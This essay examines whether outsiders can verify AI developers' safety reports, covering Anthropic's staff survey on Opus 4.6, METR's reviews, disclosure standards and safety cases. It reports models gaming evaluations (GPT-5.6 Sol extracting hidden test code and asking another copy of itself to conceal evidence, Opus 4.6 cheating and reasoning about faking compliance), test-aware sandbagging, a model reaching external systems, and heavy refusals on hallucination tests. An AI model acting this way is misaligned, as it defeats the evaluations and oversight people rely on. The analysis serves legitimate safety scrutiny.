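The form of the claim also changes. If a developer says its model scored below 0.6, one number could refute the claim. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which relies more on arguments than on scores. In the February report's section on sabotage, Anthropic quotes its own recommendation that a developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause lasting damage, then judges its own argument strong enough. That judgment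 may well be right, but a critic now has to dispute the reasoning, which requires more of the underlying evidence than disputing whether a score crossed a threshold.

The problem persisted in August, when Anthropic became less sure about Model 2 because the tests were saturated. The company also saw signs that models were speeding up research, according to Axios.

### The survey of 16 staff

Most of the tests were saturated, so the verdict on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with better tools and scaffolding, the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it, for example, run code and keep notes. The threshold was a probability above 50%.

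Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, so this time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance work. Participants drew partly on experience with versions of the model that preceded the final one. The risk report gives the result in a single sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

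The report also gives some of their reasons, which are probably the most informative part. Staff thought the model had "raw power" but lacked taste, couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself, and didn't know enough about the organisation to prioritise work. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The system card also gave the mean, 152%, which the risk report leaves out. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people found the model far more useful than their colleagues did.

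METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, gave details of the questions, which Anthropic had shared with the reviewers. On the crucial question, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. The published sentence would have been correct even if all 16 respondents had believed the model had a 40% chance of replacing a junior researcher by early summer.

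The wording also favored a low answer. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in the opening statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The heading of the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling people the purpose, but thought the title and opening statement could push them towards answers that ruled ASL-4 out. The heading seems worse to me because it tells respondents which answer is expected. METR rated the wording as a minor issue, and nobody can say how many answers it changed, if any.

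### The five who first answered otherwise

Only 11 of the 16 respondents chose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up by direct message with the five who chose a higher one. It wrote in the system card that each of them had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or lowered their view of the model's abilities after reconsidering. It also expected such assessments to become substantially more ambiguous.

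Asking people what they meant is good practice, and the question was easy to misread, but Anthropic asked only the people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose, in an invented survey of 16 people, that 12 think the chance is below 50% and four think it is higher, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong side. The first count is ten low answers and six high ones. If the company then questions only the six, it finds the three who misread and corrects the count to 13 low and three high. That count is still wrong, because one person who thinks the chance is higher remains among the low answers. Questioning everybody would have fixed both kinds of mistake.

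A conversation can also pressure people in a way that a form doesn't. If the survey's organisers tell a junior employee that their answer looks odd, the employee may come to agree. METR had no reason to think this happened here, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, Anthropic did not know whether the person thought the model met the threshold, yet the published sentence counted them among those who thought it did not. METR considered the sentence inaccurate and proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

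Each of these facts became public by a different route. The risk report did not mention any disagreement. The system card, published earlier the same month, described the five and the follow-ups. The missing answer came to light only because Anthropic gave an outside reviewer, METR, details it had not published. Anthropic deserves credit for that, since it could have sent METR the same summary it gave everyone else.

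### Whether the evidence supported the verdict

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on that evidence alone.

METR's most important objection was that the survey offered no answer between 0% and 50%. It also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, however careful the wording. In a randomised trial METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Those programmers overrated AI, so the same bias at Anthropic would make the survey too alarming. But METR was especially sceptical of people's guesses about the most that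 a new model could do with better tools, and a trial of everyday coding is weak evidence of which way those guesses err.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the rest of the argument. Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for research in every other field. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, since a model could conceivably become dangerous in biology or cybersecurity first. METR also objected that a model could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the direction, progress might become dangerously fast even though the model didn't meet Anthropic's test of full automation.

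METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from elsewhere. It had measured Opus 4.6's abilities itself, and by spring the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a whole field of research. Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its conclusion in February. The lack of reports also seems to me weaker evidence about AI research than about other fields, because a developer's own staff would probably be the first to see AI research automated and might not announce it.

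METR rated none of its objections "critical", a label it reserves for problems serious enough to make it significantly disagree with a key conclusion. But METR said that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers hadn't been good enough. The rating is therefore a better guide to whether the conclusion was right than to how well Anthropic had supported it.

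### The expected correction

On April 27, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The first assessed the risk report as it stood and listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The second assumed that Anthropic would make clear that one person had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's scaffolding. Staff had judged what the model could do with modest improvements, so omitting the word slightly overstated how much they had ruled out.

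Anthropic does not appear to have made either change. The February report on its website still has the sentence about "none of the participants", and the description of the survey still lacks "modest". Anthropic may have put a corrected edition somewhere less obvious. It does correct other documents. According to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, it changed one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6% four days after the first logged edits.

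In its second version, METR assumes the correction has been made, so it rates Anthropic's presentation of the evidence as sufficient and reports no issues with it. A footnote explains this assumption, and METR recommends that readers use the first version. But someone who opened only the second could easily think the problem had been fixed.

### What the survey was good enough for

Anthropic's leaders had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold they had set at a probability of 50%, so it was reasonable to ask people whether they put the probability above or below 50%. The leaders knew, or could find out, who the 16 respondents were, how long each had used the model and whose judgement had been good before. They also had an analysis of how staff used the model, its results on an index of general capability and examples of its mistakes. METR saw some of this material and said that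 it provided meaningful further evidence that the risk was low. If the survey proved wrong, the leaders could repeat it in a month and tighten the safeguards.

The survey was probably fine as one input to an internal decision. I think the list of things the model couldn't yet do was more useful to the company than a precise probability would have been, because staff learned from it what to watch for in the next model.

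In the published report, however, the survey had to support a different claim, that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and "below 50%" is far from enough to show that. The risk could still be very low, because replacing a junior researcher is easier than automating all research, and automating research need not end in disaster. If staff had put the chance that the model could replace a junior researcher at 20%, and one in 20 such models could go on to automate all research, the chance of full automation would be 1%, and the chance of catastrophe could be lower still. Anthropic may have reasoned this way, because it says in the report that matching junior staff on well-defined tasks is still far from automating all of its research. But it gives no estimates for the later steps, and they are less reassuring given METR's point that research might speed up dangerously without full automation.

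Outsiders also couldn't make up for the survey's weaknesses as the leaders could. They couldn't question the participants or look at the model's mistakes, and they didn't know how the first answers had divided. Anthropic could easily have put the original count of 11 and five in the same table cell as the final result without revealing anything secret. METR's main suggestion for the question itself, to add an option such as "below 1%" or let people write any percentage, would have been just as easy to adopt. That change would have made the survey more relevant to the published claim, although 16 people's guesses about whether a chance is 1% or 5% would still be fairly weak evidence.

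## What a report must disclose for outsiders to check it

Anthropic's February report left out the initial 11-to-five split in its staff survey, which it could have disclosed by adding two numbers. In many cases like this, staff know the fact missing from a safety report and could state it in a sentence. But developers still have to know which facts an outside checker will need, and researchers have tried to list them.

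### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a report should disclose about benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. Version 1 of the standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat being tested, how the test's makers built and marked it, how testers elicited the model's abilities, the model's scores, the comparison with people, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it.

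The group started from a checklist that one member, Luca Righetti of GovAI, had written for analysing such reports. Before drafting, they set four goals: companies shouldn't be able to comply superficially, the extra work should be small, nobody should have to publish dangerous details, and different graders should reach similar scores. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately and then merged their drafts. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented. Five people also tried a late draft on two real model reports, and the group reworded criteria that had confused them. STREAM is therefore a careful summary of expert judgement, but in developing it the group didn't test whether readers of a compliant report catch more mistakes.

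STREAM gives credit only for what the report itself contains, because readers shouldn't have to assemble the evidence themselves. If a developer's report leaves out human experts' scores on a benchmark, it fails the criterion for those scores, even if the benchmark's creators published them in their own paper.

The table lists nine things a report can disclose, each with an error it could expose. STREAM's checklist covers all of them except failed or excluded runs, which have no question of their own.

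| What the report discloses | An error it could expose |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and the safeguards active during the test | Staff tested an earlier or more restricted model than the one they released |
| A sample question and answer | The test asks for textbook facts, but the claim is about laboratory skill |
| The elicitation, including prompts, tools and attempts allowed | The model scored low because staff prepared it badly |
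| The number of questions and runs, with the uncertainty | A difference between two models is due to chance |
| A human baseline | A score that looks modest is better than an expert's |
| The answer format and scoring rules | An easy format hides a real improvement |
| The threshold, and whether staff set it before the test | The developer chose the pass mark after seeing the score |
| Failed or excluded runs | The average omits attempts that would have changed it |
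| The result that would have changed the decision | No possible score would have made a difference |

### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and disclosed more than most reports of the time. The graders had helped write STREAM, so they weren't neutral about its value, but they sent their scores to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the scores.

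Of STREAM's 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, so meeting most of them was clearly feasible. Individual tests met fewer. One of OpenAI's met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another met 8 of 22. No test in Anthropic's report met more than 11 of 23, and none in Google DeepMind's met more than 5 of 19. None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have refuted its conclusion.

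Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which gave Gemini an advantage in that comparison. Readers could not allow for this difference if the researchers had not reported it.

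The format of the virology test also affected OpenAI's results. OpenAI had o3 pick one correct answer from a list, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where a model has to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The newer model was better at troubleshooting virology experiments, and the easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. But OpenAI did state which format it had used, so others could work out the likely reason for the tied scores.

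Anthropic reported on a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" without publishing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. A developer can redact the dangerous parts of a sample question and still show what kind of thinking it requires.

The number 33 is useful in itself, because it shows how far chance could move the score. If a model answered 70% of the questions correctly, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval would give

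$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{33}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.16$$

So the model's true success rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere from about 54% to 86%. If the threshold were 65%, the test wouldn't reliably show whether the model was above or below it. Running the same 33 questions again would show how consistent the model's answers are, but it wouldn't make up for having so few questions.

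### What would have changed the company's mind?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, had criticized the same generation of reports more harshly. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argued that the companies published strong scores, concluded that their models were not too dangerous, and mostly didn't explain how they got from the scores to that conclusion.

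OpenAI said several of its biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 scored close to the maximum on one of the four published tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results left o3 below its risk threshold, or what result would have met it. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the main bottlenecks, but published only six multiple-choice results. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but didn't explain what most of those thresholds meant or which tests its verdict depended on. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI said this was not sufficient, but didn't say what would be.

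Stein-Perlman also suspected that the companies were getting weaker performance from their models than users would. He admitted that he had chosen his examples selectively, because the companies disclosed too little for a systematic study, but the gaps in them are large. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. A model that succeeds on 15% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73). The higher figure is relevant if a user could recognise the successful attempt, and the lower one if a failed attempt would do harm. On part of another research benchmark, a model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, although it had scored 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic said the two scores weren't directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman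 thought it should have explained why.

On the forum where Stein-Perlman posted, one reader objected that nobody had settled who decides what counts as a good test. Another defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that the tests at the time didn't require long memory or learning on the job, so even a very high score was weak evidence of danger. That argument is reasonable, and Anthropic's staff might have believed it. But it supports Stein-Perlman's main request, because readers could have assessed the argument if Anthropic had made it in the report. The commenter agreed that the missing explanation was a problem.

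Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect on what companies did. A developer could address that doubt by stating before a test which result would change its decision. McCaslin and colleagues give sample text for such a statement, in which a hypothetical developer registers with an outside party how it will interpret the results before running the test. The developer uses the 60% scored by science undergraduates as its threshold for ruling out expert laboratory skill, and would run more tests if its model scored higher. A critic could then dispute the 60% threshold or check that the further tests took place.

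### How to count a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR published a result that depended more on the scoring rule than on anything else. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

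METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted drafts containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
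|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are therefore too long for the model under the first rule but not under the other two.

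Each rule also depends on an assumption about something the testers didn't observe. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't solve the task honestly, when it may just have found a shortcut. Counting it as a success assumes the test was meant to measure skill at finding the shortcut. Discarding it assumes the remaining tasks are representative, but they weren't, because METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

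METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave a figure of 11.3 hours. Because the rule was already in place, METR couldn't choose whichever figure it liked after seeing the results, but 11.3 hours could still be wrong, and METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would have concluded that Sol was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer gives as the nearest comparison. METR based its conclusion that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It also warned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so someone repeating the test would need those as well.

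### Safety cases

Readers who have every score and scoring rule still have to work out how the results support the verdict. In a safety case, the author has to show this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), when the system is an advanced AI model, the author typically argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

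Critics of a safety case can challenge one claim at a time, as they can with the numbered claims in Anthropic's August report. Suppose a developer argues that its model won't lead to a biological attack because the model can't guide a novice through laboratory work (claim 1) and a filter stops nearly all dangerous requests (claim 2). If a critic shows that the evidence for claim 2 is weak, the developer has to find more evidence or explain why the conclusion holds without that claim. In a report written as continuous prose, the developer could more easily respond to a slightly different point from the one the critic raised.

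An author who numbers the claims must also say how they fit together. If the conclusion needs eight separate claims, and a reader is 95% sure of each, the reader should be only about 66% sure that all eight hold (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, if the claims are independent). If either of two claims would be enough, a reader who is 90% sure of each should see only a 1% chance that both are false, again assuming independence. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because a model able to hide its abilities from the testers might also be able to evade the safeguards, so both claims could fail for the same reason. Critics should probably look for such shared causes first.

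A safety case can go out of date when a model gets new tools or attackers learn new methods, so a checker also needs to know when the developer will revise it. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety cases through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Stelling and colleagues found that in version 3.0 the safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release.

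In September 2026, OpenAI put forward a proposal on safety cases for training. The month before, it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because there is no finished model to test. Its author has to argue from earlier models, how well the training system is isolated, and the staff's ability to notice trouble and stop the run. The most useful part for an outside critic would probably be a list of the observations that would halt the run, provided the company later published what it had observed.

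### What outsiders can rerun

Anyone with an account and a budget can check some claims. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran GPQA, a public benchmark of difficult science questions, on leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Most developers' own scores closely matched Epoch's, which suggests that systematic exaggeration is rare. This is reassuring about public benchmarks on released models, where outsiders could easily catch a false score, but it is weaker evidence about private tests, where developers have less reason to fear exposure.

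In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other run private tests on its models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface that customers use (OpenAI, 2025). *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, an option ordinary customers don't have.

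Each company could find things that the other's tests might miss. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful. OpenAI also said that Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, tested OpenAI's models in areas outside its own priorities.

The comparisons were much less certain. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations in which people had tricked particular OpenAI models into ignoring their instructions. The Claude models did well, but the conversations had been designed around the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, and Claude may have had different ones that nobody tested. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models far better.

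Access can also be withdrawn. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, earlier in the same month that the results of their evaluations of each other's models came out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic was glad of the precedent but expected such closely coordinated work to remain "a small part" of its safety testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which wasn't among the models tested.

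Even well-funded outsiders can't independently check much of the evidence in a safety report. Customers can't test a model that the company uses only internally, or an early version that staff tested before release. They also usually can't get a version without safeguards, which would show how much the model could help an attacker who got around them. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR such a version, along with the model's raw reasoning. Outsiders could in principle repeat trials with human participants, but these are slow and expensive. An outsider who reruns a test on the public product learns nothing about a filter that the company has switched off for its contractors.

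### How much developers disclose

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the widest scope of the recent attempts to score disclosure. The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclosed what they paid data labelers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score was 37 out of 100. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies, and the average had fallen from 58 to 41, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, or to 40, according to Stanford University (2025).

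That fall doesn't show that companies became more secretive, because the researchers had also revised the indicators for the first time, made several of them stricter and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney. Differences between companies in a single year are better evidence, and they were wide, with IBM scoring 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and that industry-wide incentives have little effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) discloses that one of its authors joined Google that October, after the team had finalised the scores. Since the index covers so much besides safety, a high total is weak evidence that outsiders could check a particular verdict on risk.

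The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) addresses that question more directly. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing to whistleblower protection. Seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to June 3 and chose their own weights for the indicators. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the area covering dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside testing, the top three companies all got a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead.

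Four of the nine companies didn't return the institute's survey. For the other five, the institute says that it can't independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some indicators also measure a company's politics more than its openness, such as whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

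Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored only the safety frameworks, but in much more detail. They judged twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, at 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for the version of its policy that preceded version 3.

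The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, almost three times the median. Much of the gap therefore comes from practices that at least one developer had already put in writing, rather than from an unrealistic standard. The weakest area was risk analysis, where combining every company's best practices would reach only 28%, so companies may lack methods there as well as willingness.

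The companies lost many points for vague wording. If a developer says that it "may consider" pausing, no later decision can break that commitment. The researchers concluded that the frameworks suited internal learning better than external accountability, because flexibility helps staff who are still working out what to do but leaves outsiders with little to check. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, so the similarity between the two groups' rankings isn't independent confirmation.

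### Is this just paperwork?

A company could do well on all these measures and still build something dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet STREAM even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. A framework can earn points for thresholds that are too high to catch anything. Companies may also fail to do what they promise in writing. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

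These are good reasons not to treat a disclosure score as a safety score, but they don't justify disclosing less. Because OpenAI stated the format of its virology test, specialists could explain why o3 had appeared no better than o1, and they gained a more accurate view of the model. Flawed tests are also easier to find when the report describes them. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage box-ticking by asking specific questions, such as what experience the question-writers had, rather than just how the developer made the test. Many of their sample answers needed only a few sentences, so the paperwork need not take much time away from safety work.

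Disclosure is much less useful when the test itself is misleading. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions until the test was over. A complete and honest description of the laboratory results would still have misled readers. AI models may do something similar without anyone having planned it. Redwood Research argues that assessments of whether models are pursuing unintended aims are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest, partly because the models can probably recognize tests and might deliberately underperform on them.

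METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and told METR about the model's misbehaviour, which included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. But METR said it could become more worried if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, distinguishing this from a real improvement would take deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

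## Outside review of a developer's own report, and what it changed

A developer can show an outside reviewer unpublished material and let the reviewer say publicly whether the developer's report is right. Anthropic has done this several times with METR, beginning with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In these reviews, METR lists its objections and describes its review process, so readers can see some of the doubts Anthropic resolved and some of the changes it made.

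### How METR reviews a report

METR receives the full report, including the passages Anthropic removes before publication, and a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team. For the 2025 pilot, it also received sample data from tests of the models' behaviour and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the ASL-4 autonomy threshold. A small METR team then questions Anthropic's staff, mostly through a shared chat channel.

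METR divides the report into claims and rates each one for adequacy of information, analytical rigour and agreement. The information is adequate if Anthropic explains its evidence clearly and leaves no gap that it could easily fill. The analysis is rigorous if the reasoning supports the claim and Anthropic is no more confident than its evidence allows. The agreement rating records whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, from the report or elsewhere.

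METR also grades each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim without overturning the main conclusion, and a critical issue would probably change that conclusion. A claim loses its rating of "sufficient" for information or rigour if it has one significant issue, but not if it has a dozen minor ones.

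These ratings only concern gaps that are easy to fill. METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* rated the information "sufficient" for 14 of 15 claims and gave no rating for the other. Yet one of METR's main complaints was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. This is consistent with the ratings because Anthropic would have needed new experiments to fill that gap. METR can also agree with a claim that Anthropic supports badly, as it did with the February report's section on automated research.

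### The pilot in October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company considered nine ways a model could commit sabotage, such as hiding flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's computers, and argued that each added little risk. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

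METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the developer confirms or denies with a short explanation. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating. Staff look for misbehaviour partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. If training has taught a model to leave out thoughts about misbehaviour, their absence is much weaker evidence that it is behaving well.

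Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. METR asked for details, and its question was specific enough that someone at Anthropic had to investigate further. Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have discovered this by testing the model, because the question was about how Anthropic had trained it.

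METR also wanted to know whether employees would give the same answers as their employer. It asked Anthropic to let staff read the completed checklist, and to let it interview people who had not yet seen the checklist and so couldn't simply repeat the official answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's. The method is good, but one interview is weak evidence that employees' answers match the company's.

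METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Of the 16 claims it rated, it agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main disagreement was about "instinctual" misbehaviour. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't carry out a complex deception without writing down a plan. METR replied that a model might learn simple habits in training, such as recognising a test and behaving well in it, and follow them without writing anything down. It still thought serious harm from such habits unlikely, because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

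Some of METR's smaller objections were to evidence that had little to do with the claim it was meant to support. Anthropic had listed the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this was barely evidence, since users may be able to jailbreak a very capable model too.

### Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026

The second review was much more critical. On February 11, Anthropic shared a draft of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 with METR, which asked for more information on over two dozen points. Anthropic received METR's draft review on February 25 and sent back a revised report on March 3, and METR updated its review to match. METR published both versions of its review but recommends the first, because it assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

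METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found significant issues with the reasoning behind eight of the 15 claims. The most important issue concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and investigations it uses to check whether a model pursues aims of its own. Many of the tests were invented scenarios, and METR expected models to recognise them as artificial. Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or what difference it made.

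METR had also seen enough misbehaviour elsewhere to wonder what else the assessment might have missed. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, though it used different software and detection methods for the two models. In an outside experiment, Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about faking its compliance in two of 250 observations. METR didn't regard any of this as a sign of a coherent hidden plan.

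METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had not shown what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mostly on the survey of 16 employees, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. METR wanted predictions that a test could refute, such as how long or complex a task the model could complete.

METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But it was "uncertain" about the next claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Finding nothing is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden what the testers were looking for, so METR's agreement with the first claim supports Anthropic's conclusion less than it appears to in the table of ratings.

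METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Suppose a model with dangerous goals would have a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in that time. A reader who had put the chance of such goals at 2% should then reduce it to about 1.4%. The reduction would be smaller for a model that waits for a good opportunity. The absence of surprises is probably better evidence about abilities, because thousands of users had been trying to get the most out of the model. A company doesn't have evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model.

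### What Anthropic's private answers did

Some of Anthropic's private answers in February and March removed METR's doubts, and others created new ones.

| What Anthropic told METR privately | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|
| When the model cheated on impossible tasks, it generally mentioned this in its reasoning | METR withdrew a minor objection |
| The model had scored low on a test of rare, deliberate misbehaviour, a score missing from the report | METR withdrew a minor objection |
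| Why the model refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did | METR withdrew a minor objection |
| How Anthropic had checked its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and that its scan had failed on 4% of them | METR reduced a significant objection to a minor one, but the 4% left some uncertainty |
| An experiment on carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had flaws, and the model's real performance was probably lower than reported | METR worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more about Anthropic's other experiments |
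| How the model's scale and training differed from those of Opus 4.5 | METR could not draw strong reassurance from the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 |

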